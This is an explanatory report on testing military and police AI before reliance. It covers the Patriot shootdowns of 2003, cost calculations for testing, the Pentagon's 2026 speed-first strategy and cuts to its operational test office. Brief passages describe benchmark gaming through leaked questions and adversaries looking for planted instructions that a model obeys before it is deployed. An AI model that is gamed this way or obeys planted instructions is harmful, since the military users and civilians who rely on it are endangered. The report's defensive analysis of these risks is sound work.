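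Executive Gov reports that the benchmarks must also resist gaming. A developer who has seen the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of how the model performs on other work. Keeping the questions secret helps only if the supplier cannot record them during the test, which is a good reason to run the model on the government's own computers. NIST is using secrecy in a similar way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's platform, announced in July 2026, will grade models on data that only NIST provides.

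Companies had until 24 March to submit proposals for MYSTIC DEPOT. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or the intelligence office has since awarded a contract, and no results from the system seem to be public.

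## What are the arguments for testing before reliance?

Advocates give five main reasons to test a military or police system before relying on it, even though testing takes time and money and cannot rule out every failure. Flaws are cheaper to fix early, sellers have reasons to hide them, and operators need to know when to doubt a machine. The people harmed by errors never agreed to the risk, and unknown faults could help start a war. Someone who rejects one of these arguments can still accept the others.

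### The Patriot missile in 2003

One argument for testing before reliance is that complex systems usually contain flaws that a trial could reveal, and that a flaw does far more damage once people depend on the system. An army should therefore look for flaws first, provided the search costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile, a highly automated system older than modern AI, is a common example of the damage a flaw can do in use.

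The Patriot missile system entered service in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War the US Army has used it mainly against ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. In early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

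The Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In the Army Research Laboratory study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war. Nine stopped enemy missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three shortcomings in the Patriot missile system. The electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Batteries received little information from other radars and command posts. The system also operated largely automatically, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced nine missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

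About 60 batteries were watching those flights, and the board estimated that the Patriots had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. If there were two million chances, even an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootdowns on average. No peacetime test could have measured so low a rate directly, because it would have needed about three million trials without an error to support it. But testers could separately check each safeguard, such as the identification signal or the software's ability to tell an aircraft from a missile.

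Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the warnings were not included in the crews' training. The Defense Science Board adds that the identification signal had performed poorly in many exercises, and says it "remains puzzled" that nobody had made sure it was robustly fixed.

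Testers had already found the Patriot's flaws, and three people died anyway. This is the best objection to using the Patriot as an argument for testing, because the case does not show what happens when an army skips its tests. It does show that a known flaw can kill people when a system is used, and that testing prevents harm only if somebody acts on the results. The army could also have tightened the rules for firing, which would have been easier than rewriting the software. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told the Los Angeles Times that crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if the Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles. The coalition controlled the sky over Iraq, so almost any aircraft there was friendly.

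### What a test is worth

A calculation shows when the argument from cost succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw and a test has a 60% chance of finding it. The flaw would cost $100 million if the army fielded the system unrepaired, and $10 million to repair beforehand. Let $p$ be the chance of a flaw, $d$ the chance that the test finds it, $L$ the loss in use and $R$ the cost of repair.

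Without a test, the expected loss is $pL$, or $10 million. With a test, a flaw that slips through costs $p(1-d)L$, or $4 million on average, and repairs cost $pdR$, or $0.6 million. The expected saving is the difference:

$$p\,d\,(L-R) = 0.1 \times 0.6 \times (100-10) = 5.4 \text{ million}$$

A test that costs $2 million therefore leaves a net gain of $3.4 million and is worthwhile unless the delay causes a larger loss. Advocates of testing and advocates of speed mainly disagree about how large that loss is in a war or an arms race.

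The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Expected saving | Gain after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $5.4 million | $3.4 million |
| The chance of a flaw is 3% | $1.6 million | −$0.4 million |
| The test finds only 20% of flaws | $1.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| The army repairs only a third of the flaws it finds | $1.8 million | −$0.2 million |

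The last row resembles the Patriot case. With these figures, an army that acts on fewer than about 37% of its test findings would be better off not paying for the tests, though acting on more of the findings would be better still.

An army seldom knows these probabilities before it tests, but it can estimate them roughly from similar systems. It can also work out how unlikely a flaw would have to be for the test to lose money. In this example the chance would have to be below 3.7%, and few people would be that confident about a new model in a war. Deaths are harder to put a price on, but an army in effect does so when it decides not to test.

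### Sellers who know more than buyers

A buyer cannot find a model's weaknesses by looking at it, and a seller who knows of some earns more by playing them down. If both claims are true, the seller's word is weak evidence, and someone with no stake in the sale should test the model.

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states' legal duties and public commitments on military AI together require an "independent capacity to test supplier claims". States could build expertise in their procurement agencies or use outside evaluators they trust. Britain already has a platform, the AI Model Arena, that compares models against defence benchmarks. Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test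 methods, so that companies can design for those requirements instead of making expensive changes later.

Their report draws on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so it does not measure how often suppliers exaggerate. There is some other evidence that they do. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, discusses Dutch defence research on drone swarms and concludes that reliable military AI is much harder to build than "current marketing narratives" suggest. The US Navy's complaint that company representatives had misguided it about the drone boats off California is more direct evidence, but it is only one case.

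A lack of tests also hurts careful companies. Suppose one supplier spends $5 million to protect its detector against camouflage and a rival spends nothing. If the army cannot tell the two products apart, it will probably buy the cheaper one, and the careful supplier has little reason to spend the money next time. An independent test lets the careful supplier show its product is better.

Companies can reply that they know their products better than any outsider, and that a bad reputation would lose them future sales. Reputation works well when failures are as visible as a stopped engine, but less well for detectors, because an army may never learn which tanks a detector missed, and years may pass between the sale and the first war. Independent testers can still use the company's knowledge by starting from its results, repeating a sample of them, and spending the rest of their time on conditions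 the company left out.

Poorer countries may not be able to afford even that. The Future Society, a policy organisation, describes a brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah on weapons sold to African states. Buyers there often have to rely on the supplier's account of how a weapon identifies targets and when it withholds force. Gor and Yeboah propose that contracts set enforceable conditions and that states in a region jointly maintain the means to test compliance. If ten states split a $2 million test equally, each would pay $200,000 but would still need to check conditions specific to its own territory.

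### Comiter's plan for a review matched to the use

Independent tests of every system would be wasteful, since some can do little harm. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed matching the security review to the system's use. Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science, called this "AI security compliance" and modelled it on the rules that protect card payments.

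Before adopting a system, an organisation would answer five questions. How much value does the system add? How easily could an adversary attack it? What damage would an attack do? What would be lost by going without the system? Is there an alternative that does not use AI? The answers determine how much to rely on AI, from full autonomy through various degrees of human oversight to no AI at all.

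Comiter applies the questions to a social network's filter for extremist posts. Attackers can fool the filter, but at worst the network ends up as if it had no filter. No other method can handle so many posts, so AI is suitable. But Comiter concludes that AI may not be well suited to identifying enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the army guards its training data perfectly, the enemy can record the signatures of its own aircraft, build a similar model and practise attacks on it.

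The review would continue after the decision to use AI. The owner would have to protect the data and the model, watch for intruders and plan its response to an attack. The owner would also keep a map of which systems share data or models, so that when an adversary compromises one, it knows at once which others are in danger. Compliance would be compulsory for government systems and the companies that supply them, and for private uses where an attack could seriously endanger the public. Elsewhere it would be voluntary. Comiter would also apply the questions to systems already in service and take the most vulnerable offline until their owners had fixed them.

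Matching the review to the use fits the calculation above, because a test saves little when the possible loss is small. But the organisation that wants the system would answer the five questions itself, and Comiter accepts that its estimate of value will be subjective. He says only that organisations "may wish" to conduct red-team exercises, so an army could complete the review without anyone attacking the model. The independent testing that Goussac and Boulanin want would fill that gap. Because Comiter's review is about attacks, it could also miss errors that occur without an adversary, such as false matches in police face recognition.

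### Operators who know when to doubt

One argument for testing is that operators need to know when to trust a machine. They have to decide, often quickly, whether to accept what it suggests, and to decide well they need to know where it tends to be wrong. People can learn this from tests or from mistakes in use, and in war those mistakes may kill someone.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that language models can produce fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, which encourages operators to defer to them too much. They also warn that operators will distrust and bypass a model if nobody has mapped its failures. It is hard to know how far to trust a model partly because reliability differs so much between tasks. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions.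 When asked about things that do not exist, models invented an answer up to 94% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a user who had seen only a model's best task would still trust it too much on the others.

Hawley's study of the Patriot describes how automation bias developed in one army. Michael Vane, the general who requested the study, worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation". The apparent success of Patriots in the Gulf War had encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The crews were poorly prepared to notice when the software made a mistake. Hawley puts much of the blame on the designers, trainers and commanders who created this situation over many years.

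The 18% error rate does not measure automation bias, because 11 engagements are too few and the crews also lacked good information from other sources. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS air-defence system and attributes the bias partly to an organisation's training, processes and policies. If so, an army can reduce the bias, but a comparison of two cases cannot show by how much.

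An invented example shows how much knowing a system's limits could help. A detector makes 900 suggestions in clear weather, 98% of them right, and 100 in snow, 60% of them right. It therefore makes 18 errors in clear weather and 40 in snow, and its overall accuracy is 94%. The crew has time to check 100 suggestions, and checking catches three out of four errors among the suggestions checked.

If the crew knows only the overall accuracy and checks at random, it will catch about four of the 58 errors. If it knows about the snow and spends the same effort checking all the suggestions involving snow, it will catch 30, about seven times as many.

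One objection is that crews under pressure forget warnings or have no time to use them. A Patriot crew may have only seconds to decide. A leaflet about the software's weaknesses would probably not help much, but realistic practice might. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that "contain unbriefed surprises". Test results can supply these scenarios because they show which situations the system handles badly. Where even trained crews would be too slow, commanders can use the results to decide in advance when the system may fire automatically.

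### People who never agreed to the risk

The argument from consent concerns people who are exposed to a system's errors without having agreed to its use. A family living near a target did not agree to the army's reliance on its detector, and people whose photographs are in a police database cannot withdraw from searches. A state that imposes a serious risk on people who cannot refuse it owes them good reason to think the risk is acceptable. That must include evidence of how often the system is wrong, so the state should gather this evidence before using the system.

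The Future Society makes part of this argument when it warns that untestable claims may lead to civilian harm that states cannot properly investigate and for which no supplier is held to account. Governments have also accepted some of the argument in principle. Goussac and Boulanin compared policies on military AI and found that most call for deliberate steps to reduce harmful bias, which they interpret as requiring states to assess the effects on people systematically.

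Self-interest may not be enough to make an army run the test, as the cost calculation helps to explain. Suppose the army bears only $20 million of the $100 million loss and strangers bear the rest. The army's own expected saving is then $0.1 \times 0.6 \times (20-10)$, or $0.6 million, so it would refuse to pay $2 million for the test. The test is still worth $3.4 million more than it costs when everyone's losses are counted. A duty to those strangers gives the army a reason to run it anyway.

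The argument would not forbid artillery or ordinary policing, even though nobody consents to those either, because it requires evidence rather than consent. Armies test how widely shells scatter before they fire near a town, and courts can question a witness who identifies a suspect. Using an untested model would mean accepting a lower standard for AI than for older methods.

It is harder to say who should see the evidence. British police could show the public how their face recognition performed in tests, but an army would struggle to share its results with villagers in a war zone. A court or parliamentary committee could examine the results on their behalf, but villagers in another country would have little reason to trust it. The argument from consent therefore sets a standard that police can meet more easily than armies at war.

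### Mistakes that could start a war

SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI could threaten strategic stability, especially if states build it into nuclear systems. Strategic stability roughly means that no government has a strong reason to strike first. In a crisis, a government may respond to an AI system's error as if it were a real attack. Testing can reduce this risk of accidental escalation, because commanders who know how often the system is wrong, and in what conditions, are less likely to act on its errors.

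Suppose an early-warning system sounds an alarm, and let $a$ be the chance of a real attack that night, $s$ the chance that the system detects a real attack, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a quiet night. The chance that the alarm is real is

$$\frac{as}{as+(1-a)f}$$

In an invented example, $a$ is one in 10,000 and $s$ is 99%. An alarm is then 91% likely to be real if the false alarm rate $f$ is one in 100,000, but only 9% likely if $f$ is one in 1,000. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a commander who does not know $f$ cannot tell whether to prepare for war or have the system checked for a fault.

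SIPRI notes that existing initiatives mostly aim to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Human control protects against a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a human who greatly underestimates the false alarm rate could still make a disastrous decision. Tests can only partly correct that error, because it would take about 300,000 nights without a false alarm to support a rate below one in 100,000. Engineers would have to rely on simulations, and a prudent commander would assume that the true rate is higher.

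Tests might also help rival states reassure each other. Goussac and Boulanin describe reviews of whether new weapons comply with international law as confidence-building measures, and good reviews need evidence about how the weapon behaves.

The best objection to the argument from escalation is that a rival cannot check the test results, and that some results would make war more likely. If tests showed that AI could find nearly all of an enemy's hidden missiles, a government might be more tempted to strike first. This objection has no full answer. Knowing a system's strengths may not encourage caution the way knowing its limits does, so the argument mainly supports testing how systems fail. It is also the least proven of the five arguments, because public evidence of AI errors causing or nearly causing a war is lacking.

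### False assurance

Some critics object that tests can do harm, because a system that passes may seem safer than it is. Goussac and Boulanin, who favour testing, admit that the methods for testing machine-learning systems are "far from comprehensive". Jiang and colleagues find that evaluations do not adequately reflect the risks of real use.

The objection has some mathematical support. In the example with a 10% chance of a flaw, a clean result lowers that chance to

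$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4.3\%$$

This is less than half the original risk, but it is not zero. Suppose the clean result gives the army enough confidence to use the system twice as widely, which doubles the loss from a flaw to $200 million. The expected loss from flaws the test misses is then $8 million. Repairs add $0.6 million and the test adds $2 million, for a total of $10.6 million, compared with $10 million for the army that never tested. The wider use presumably brings benefits too, but the test would no longer have reduced the total expected cost.

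However, an army can also gain false assurance by going without tests. Without test results, it will judge a system by anecdotes, demonstrations and sales brochures, which usually make the system look better than a trial would. Operational tests revealed the weakness that the Patriot's wartime reputation had hidden.

The sensible remedy is to rely on a system only in conditions where evidence shows it works. For example, operators would not use a detector in snow until it had passed a winter trial. Sofia and colleagues propose a similar sequence for bringing civilian technology into defence, with adversarial testing first, then trials with real operators, and then full use.

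### Flaws that an enemy could read about

Test results can help an adversary. Comiter acknowledges that fairness checks often rely on publishing a system's data, methods and models, which makes attacks easier. He suggests restricting such audits to a trusted third party.

An army can test a system without publishing everything it learns. A crew needs to know that its detector fails in snow, but it does not need the printed pattern that hides a tank from the detector. Even a simple error rate may need protection, since an enemy who knew the detector failed in snow could wait for snow to attack. A parliamentary committee could see the error rates in private, and the public could at least learn who ran the test and whether the system met its requirements.

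Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, points out that it makes outside evaluation difficult. It can also leave a flaw open to anyone else who finds it. Comiter notes that the US National Security Agency was criticised for not disclosing EternalBlue, a way of breaking into computers that was later used in the severe WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. If the agency had reported the weakness promptly, the software's owner could have fixed it earlier.

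Comiter thinks disclosure achieves less for AI, because he believes nobody can fully repair the weaknesses that allow these attacks. But an owner who learns of a weakness can still restrict the system's use, add another sensor or withdraw it. Controlling who sees the results is a better answer to the objection about disclosure than not testing, because an owner who does not know of a flaw is exposed to any enemy who finds it independently.

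### People make mistakes too

People also misidentify suspects and attack the wrong targets. Comiter recounts how the Allies used inflatable tanks in 1944 to convince German reconnaissance that they would invade France at Calais instead of Normandy. If human analysts are so easy to fool, it may seem unfair to require more evidence before relying on a machine that could do better.

This is a strong objection to requiring AI to be perfect. If people miss 8% of vehicles and a model misses 5%, rejecting the model because it makes errors would mean missing more vehicles. But this comparison requires both error rates, so the objection supports testing people and machines on the same task. Answering Comiter's question about alternatives requires the same comparison.

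The case for testing rests on more than the number of errors a model makes, because copies of one model cannot correct each other the way analysts who disagree can. People and software also affect each other. CNAS (2017) attributes the Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so a test of the software alone would not have shown how badly the two could perform together.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot crews more control. That was reasonable when many friendly aircraft were flying, but crews might react too slowly during a heavy missile attack. An army would need to compare crews alone, software alone and both together in each situation.

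Such a comparison takes a fairly large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 8% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need to show about 1,050 vehicles to the people and another 1,050 to the model. They could probably use fewer if both examined the same pictures.

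## Does the need for speed outweigh the need for tests?

Soldiers do without a tool while their army tests it, and in a war or a race with a rival, that delay can also lead to deaths. The Pentagon's leaders believe that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than fielding flawed AI, and they have changed the department's rules accordingly.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made the case for speed in a memo of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He says the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not define "alignment", which AI researchers normally use to mean how well a system pursues the goals people intend.

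Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to have the newest frontier models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by law. His list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. In a speech that month he said the Pentagon would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires, but it could presumably waive much of the testing required by the Pentagon's own manuals.

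Hegseth has good reason to be impatient. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) cites the agency's June 2025 finding that the expected time for 79 major weapon programmes to deliver a first usable version averaged about 12 years, up from about ten in 2019. If a language model took even two years to reach the military, it would be far behind what anyone could use at home.

Delay also keeps older and possibly worse tools in use. British police, for example, still search the national database with the software that showed bias in tests, while its more accurate replacement has not yet been introduced.

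Hegseth's other main argument is that an army learns by using a tool. He wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Suppose each round of use and repair makes a tool 5% better. After a year, an army that completes a round every month has a tool $1.05^{12}$, or about 1.8, times as good as the original. An army that completes a round every six months has improved its tool by only 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

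This assumes that every update is an improvement. If three of the twelve monthly updates each made the tool 15% worse and nobody noticed, the result would be

$$1.05^{9} \times 0.85^{3} \approx 0.95$$

The tool would then be slightly worse than at the start. An army that tested each update quickly and rejected the three bad ones would end the year with a tool about 1.55 times as good as the original. An army that updates often therefore needs quick tests more than one that rarely does.

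The strategy requires the AI office to track how fast projects deploy, how much people use each tool and how each tool affects missions. The last two will largely determine future funding. None of these measures is explicitly an error rate. Effects on missions could include errors, but only if somebody records them. Heavy use may just mean that commanders told their staff to use the tool.

Removing barriers has not always produced speed. The strategy required seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop agents for battle management, to demonstrate something to users within six months. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They support much of the Pentagon's removal of old rules, but think it now needs the staff, policies and infrastructure to use what it buys.

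### A memorandum that asks for both

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and lists testing among the "rigorous security and functionality measures" that agencies must carry out.

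Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from prioritising governance to prioritising adoption. That fits the memorandum's opening complaint about "undue bureaucracy", but it understates how much testing work the memorandum orders. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had 120 days to submit standard test methods. Other officials had to plan a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would stop a company from quietly replacing a model that an army has already tested.

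The memorandum's demanding definition of robustness covers performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A vehicle detector meant for summer would have to keep some of its accuracy in snow.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum mandates deploying new models within a month, names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The first complaint seems mistaken, because the 30-day rule comes from the January strategy and the published memorandum has no such deadline. The second is only partly right, since the memorandum says who must write the test methods. The complaint about money is fair. The timing is also awkward, because the test methods were due in early October, almost nine months after Hegseth ordered the rapid deployments they should cover.

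Both documents cite rivals to justify haste. The White House asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but neither published text gives evidence of how quickly China or Russia fields such systems, how they test them, or how well they work. This evidence is crucial to the argument because waiting is dangerous if a rival's hastily fielded AI works, but if it often fails, an army that moves as quickly may have the same failures.

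### What combat can teach

Combat tests a weapon against people who are really trying to defeat it, and they may use tricks that no red team thought of. In Ukraine, jamming cut the radio links of so many drones that both armies began using drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Ukrainian soldiers also stopped using Anduril's unreliable Altius drones more than a year before others crashed in US tests.

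A long test can use up much of a countermeasure's useful life. Suppose engineers write guidance software that copes with the enemy's current jammers, and the enemy will replace those jammers in ten weeks. A six-week test would use up 60% of the software's useful life, while a two-day test would use up about 3%. For an aircraft that will serve for 30 years, six weeks is only about 0.4%. A six-week test can therefore be sensible for an aircraft but far too long for the software on a cheap drone.

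Errors are hard to count in combat because crews seldom learn which tanks the detector missed, and units that suffer the worst failures may not survive to report them. An army that checks a sample of the footage afterwards has something close to an operational test.

Failures also vary in how much harm they do. Soldiers already under fire may reasonably accept a drone that fails one time in five, if the alternative is no drone and a failure destroys only the drone. Hegseth wants rapid work in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement", and Anduril similarly defended its failed trials as a necessary part of development. Accepting failure in this way is much harder to defend for a system that suggests which buildings to bomb, because a wrong suggestion can kill the people inside.

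### Distrust and exploitation

An army gains nothing from a tool that its soldiers refuse to use. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators bypass untested models. They argue that military competition depends on how broadly an army uses a technology, not on who fields the most advanced version first. Suppose 30% of crews would use an untested tool that arrives today, while 80% would use a tested one that arrives two months later. Over a year, the untested tool would get an average of 3.6 months of use per crew, and the tested one would get eight.

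Those percentages are invented, and Kane and Chaudhry do not measure how often distrust has this effect. The Pentagon's assistant platform, GenAI.mil, is a partial counterexample, because its use grew very quickly. People evidently adopt quickly fielded tools for office work, where they can correct a bad draft, but this does not show whether a crew would trust an untested tool with their lives.

Haste can also help an adversary. The 30-day period starts when a company releases a model to the public, so a foreign intelligence service can often get access to it on the same day. The service then has up to a month to look for planted instructions that the model obeys, and it knows roughly when the Pentagon plans to start using the model. The military version may have different instructions and safeguards, so some attacks will fail, but others will probably still work, as they did in the RAND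 experiment when attackers practised on substitute models.

Waiting longer than 30 days would not remove this problem, because the adversary would also have longer to practise. A better option would be to give government testers the model before the public gets it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the Pentagon could ask its suppliers for similar access. It could then keep to the 30-day rule and still have several more weeks for tests.

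### Cuts at the operational test office

The Pentagon has fewer people to oversee its tests than it had two years ago. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to an August letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink.

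Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He said these functions made it harder for the Pentagon to deploy the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week, and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

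The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office seems to have regained some of the posts it lost. Its cyber assessment unit, which matters most for attacks on software, went from ten posts to five and then back up to nine.

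The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from about two before the cut to nearly six after it, or about four at the January staffing level.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they were now responsible for more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They expected a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officers have an interest in a larger office, so their opinion is not conclusive. However, the members of Congress say that by May 2026 the Pentagon had given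 them no analysis to justify the cuts.

In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 weapons programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Senator Warren's staff. The office's own officers told the GAO that the services could use that route to avoid some operational tests. The GAO's audit covers weapons in general and gives no separate figures for those that use AI.

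Outsiders can now see less of the office's work too. By 31 July 2026 its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security", according to POGO, a watchdog group. On 17 August POGO found that the files were still on the site without links, and it republished them. A critic quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) said Congress would have much less information when deciding how to buy weapons. The reports were written for the public, and the Pentagon had released such reports for years, although an enemy might learn something useful from a test report.

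### Faster tests instead of fewer

Slow testing is a problem, but an army can fix it without giving up the tests. The GAO argued in December 2025 that programme managers often blame tests for delays that started much earlier, when somebody approved an unrealistic plan. In those cases the test only reveals the problem, and removing it would leave the flaw in place until soldiers discovered it.

The GAO recommended four practices it had found at leading companies: involving testers while a programme's managers are still deciding what to buy, testing in short repeated cycles, using digital twins (software copies of the real system), and getting regular feedback from the people who will use the system. Some of these changes are simple. Officials at the Air Force's test centre told the auditors that testers had historically not shared their findings with developers until somebody signed the final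 report. Sharing them on the day of the test would save time without removing any trials. The Army has built digital models of its vehicle test ranges, so it can simulate weather that the real range does not have on a given day.

The Pentagon accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The congressional letter of August 2026 says the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them. In November 2025, Hegseth issued a separate memo to modernise test facilities and reduce oversight of tests. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the fiscal 2027 defence bill would authorise regional test hubs, partly to make testing more efficient.

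Automated testing suits frontier models particularly well, because each new version can go through all the old tests in a day or two. MYSTIC DEPOT, the common test system that the Pentagon wants to buy, is meant to do this. A 30-day schedule could easily fit such a run and then a week or two of red-team attacks, but not testing through a winter or a long exercise with crews who have had time to learn how the tool behaves. Approval after 30 days should therefore cover only the conditions that testers have tried.

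Limited release can fill part of the gap. Suppose a new assistant makes a serious error in one of every 10,000 requests. If 1,000 volunteers each make ten requests a day, they will meet about one such error a day, and the chance of seeing none in five days is only 0.7%. If two million people used the assistant at the same rate from the first day, they would meet about 2,000 errors a day. The small release reveals the fault with far less harm, provided the volunteers recognise and report errors.

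An adversary who has found a planted instruction that works may save it until the assistant reaches everyone, because using it on the 1,000 volunteers in a limited release would reveal it too early. Limited release is therefore a poor way to find attacks, although it is a good way to find accidental errors. The red team is still necessary, and so is a quick way to return to the previous model.

### Where delay costs more than error

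Comiter's proposal to match the security review to the system's use also suggests how to decide when speed should outweigh testing. The decision depends on what people would use during testing, whether anyone can undo an error, and how fast the enemy is changing.

| Use | What a month's delay costs | What an error costs | Which matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a security hole that intruders are using | Intruders keep their access | An outage that engineers can usually reverse | Delay |
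| Drafting routine office documents | Some staff time | A bad draft that someone can correct | Delay |
| Helping small drones resist new jamming at the front | Lost drones, and soldiers without support | Mostly more lost drones | Delay, after a short test |
| Suggesting targets near civilians | Slower work with the existing tools | Deaths | Error |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | Little, if the existing system works | Possibly a war | Error |
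| Searching for suspects by face | Slower investigations, or longer use of older software | A wrongful arrest | Usually error |

The risk of using the same software can change with the setting. A drone that finds its own target in the last seconds of flight adds little risk over an empty trench line, but a great deal over a town. An air-defence system needs quick updates when attack drones raid a city every night, but if airliners or friendly aircraft share the sky, a rushed update could lead to shootdowns like those by Patriot missiles in 2003.

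The January strategy does not make these distinctions. Its 30-day rule applies to the newest models at every level of the armed forces, whether a clerk uses them for travel forms or an officer uses them in Maven to choose targets. The Pentagon could keep the rule for office work and leave the previous model in Maven until the new one had passed its tests there. During the delay, the armed forces would lose only the new model's advantage over the previous one, which is usually much less than they would lose by having no model at all. In the earlier example, where a test produced a net gain of $3.4 million, skipping the test would make sense only if a 30-day delay cost more than about $113,000 a day.

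If managers whom the Pentagon ranks by speed decide which uses are dangerous, they will be tempted to call a use harmless. An independent tester should be able to challenge that decision, and a named official should sign any waiver. Hegseth's strategy promises "single accountable leaders" for its main projects. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme.

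Police have much less reason to hurry than an army at war. A new face recognition system may help to catch a violent offender sooner, but criminals do not replace their countermeasures every ten weeks, as armies replace jammers. A force can usually spend a few months testing the system on realistic pictures while its detectives carry on with their existing methods. The exception is when the new system would replace software that is known to be worse. Testers should then compare the two directly and let the force switch as soon as the new one has proved better on the kind of pictures the force uses.

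## Which tests do laws and procurement rules require?

A country's law may require different tests of the same face recognition software depending on whether the police or the army buys it. The European Union's AI Act will require the company that sells it to the police to test its accuracy and resistance to attack, but the act does not cover versions made only for the army. British police have to check such software for racial bias, because a court ruled in 2020 that one force had failed to do so. The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write standards for testing its AI, with a deadline in 2027.

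| Rule | What needs checking | Who checks | When | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, section 1533 | Major Pentagon AI systems | The Pentagon | By January 2028 | Nothing specified |
| US defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Security of AI the Pentagon uses or buys | The Pentagon, and later its contractors | First reports due in 2026, no date for contractor rules | Nothing specified |
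| EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and security of high-risk police AI | The supplier, sometimes a regulator | Before sale or use, from December 2027 | No lawful sale, and fines |
| UK equality duty | Bias in police software | The police force | Before and during use | A court can rule the use unlawful |
| Planned UK face recognition law | Bias by age, gender or race | An independent tester | Not yet known | A regulator could pause use |
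| UK defence ministry policy | Dependability of the ministry's AI | The project team | Throughout the system's life | Internal action only |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Whether a new weapon would break international law | The state that develops or buys it | During development or purchase | No inspector and no set penalty |

### The US defence act for fiscal 2026

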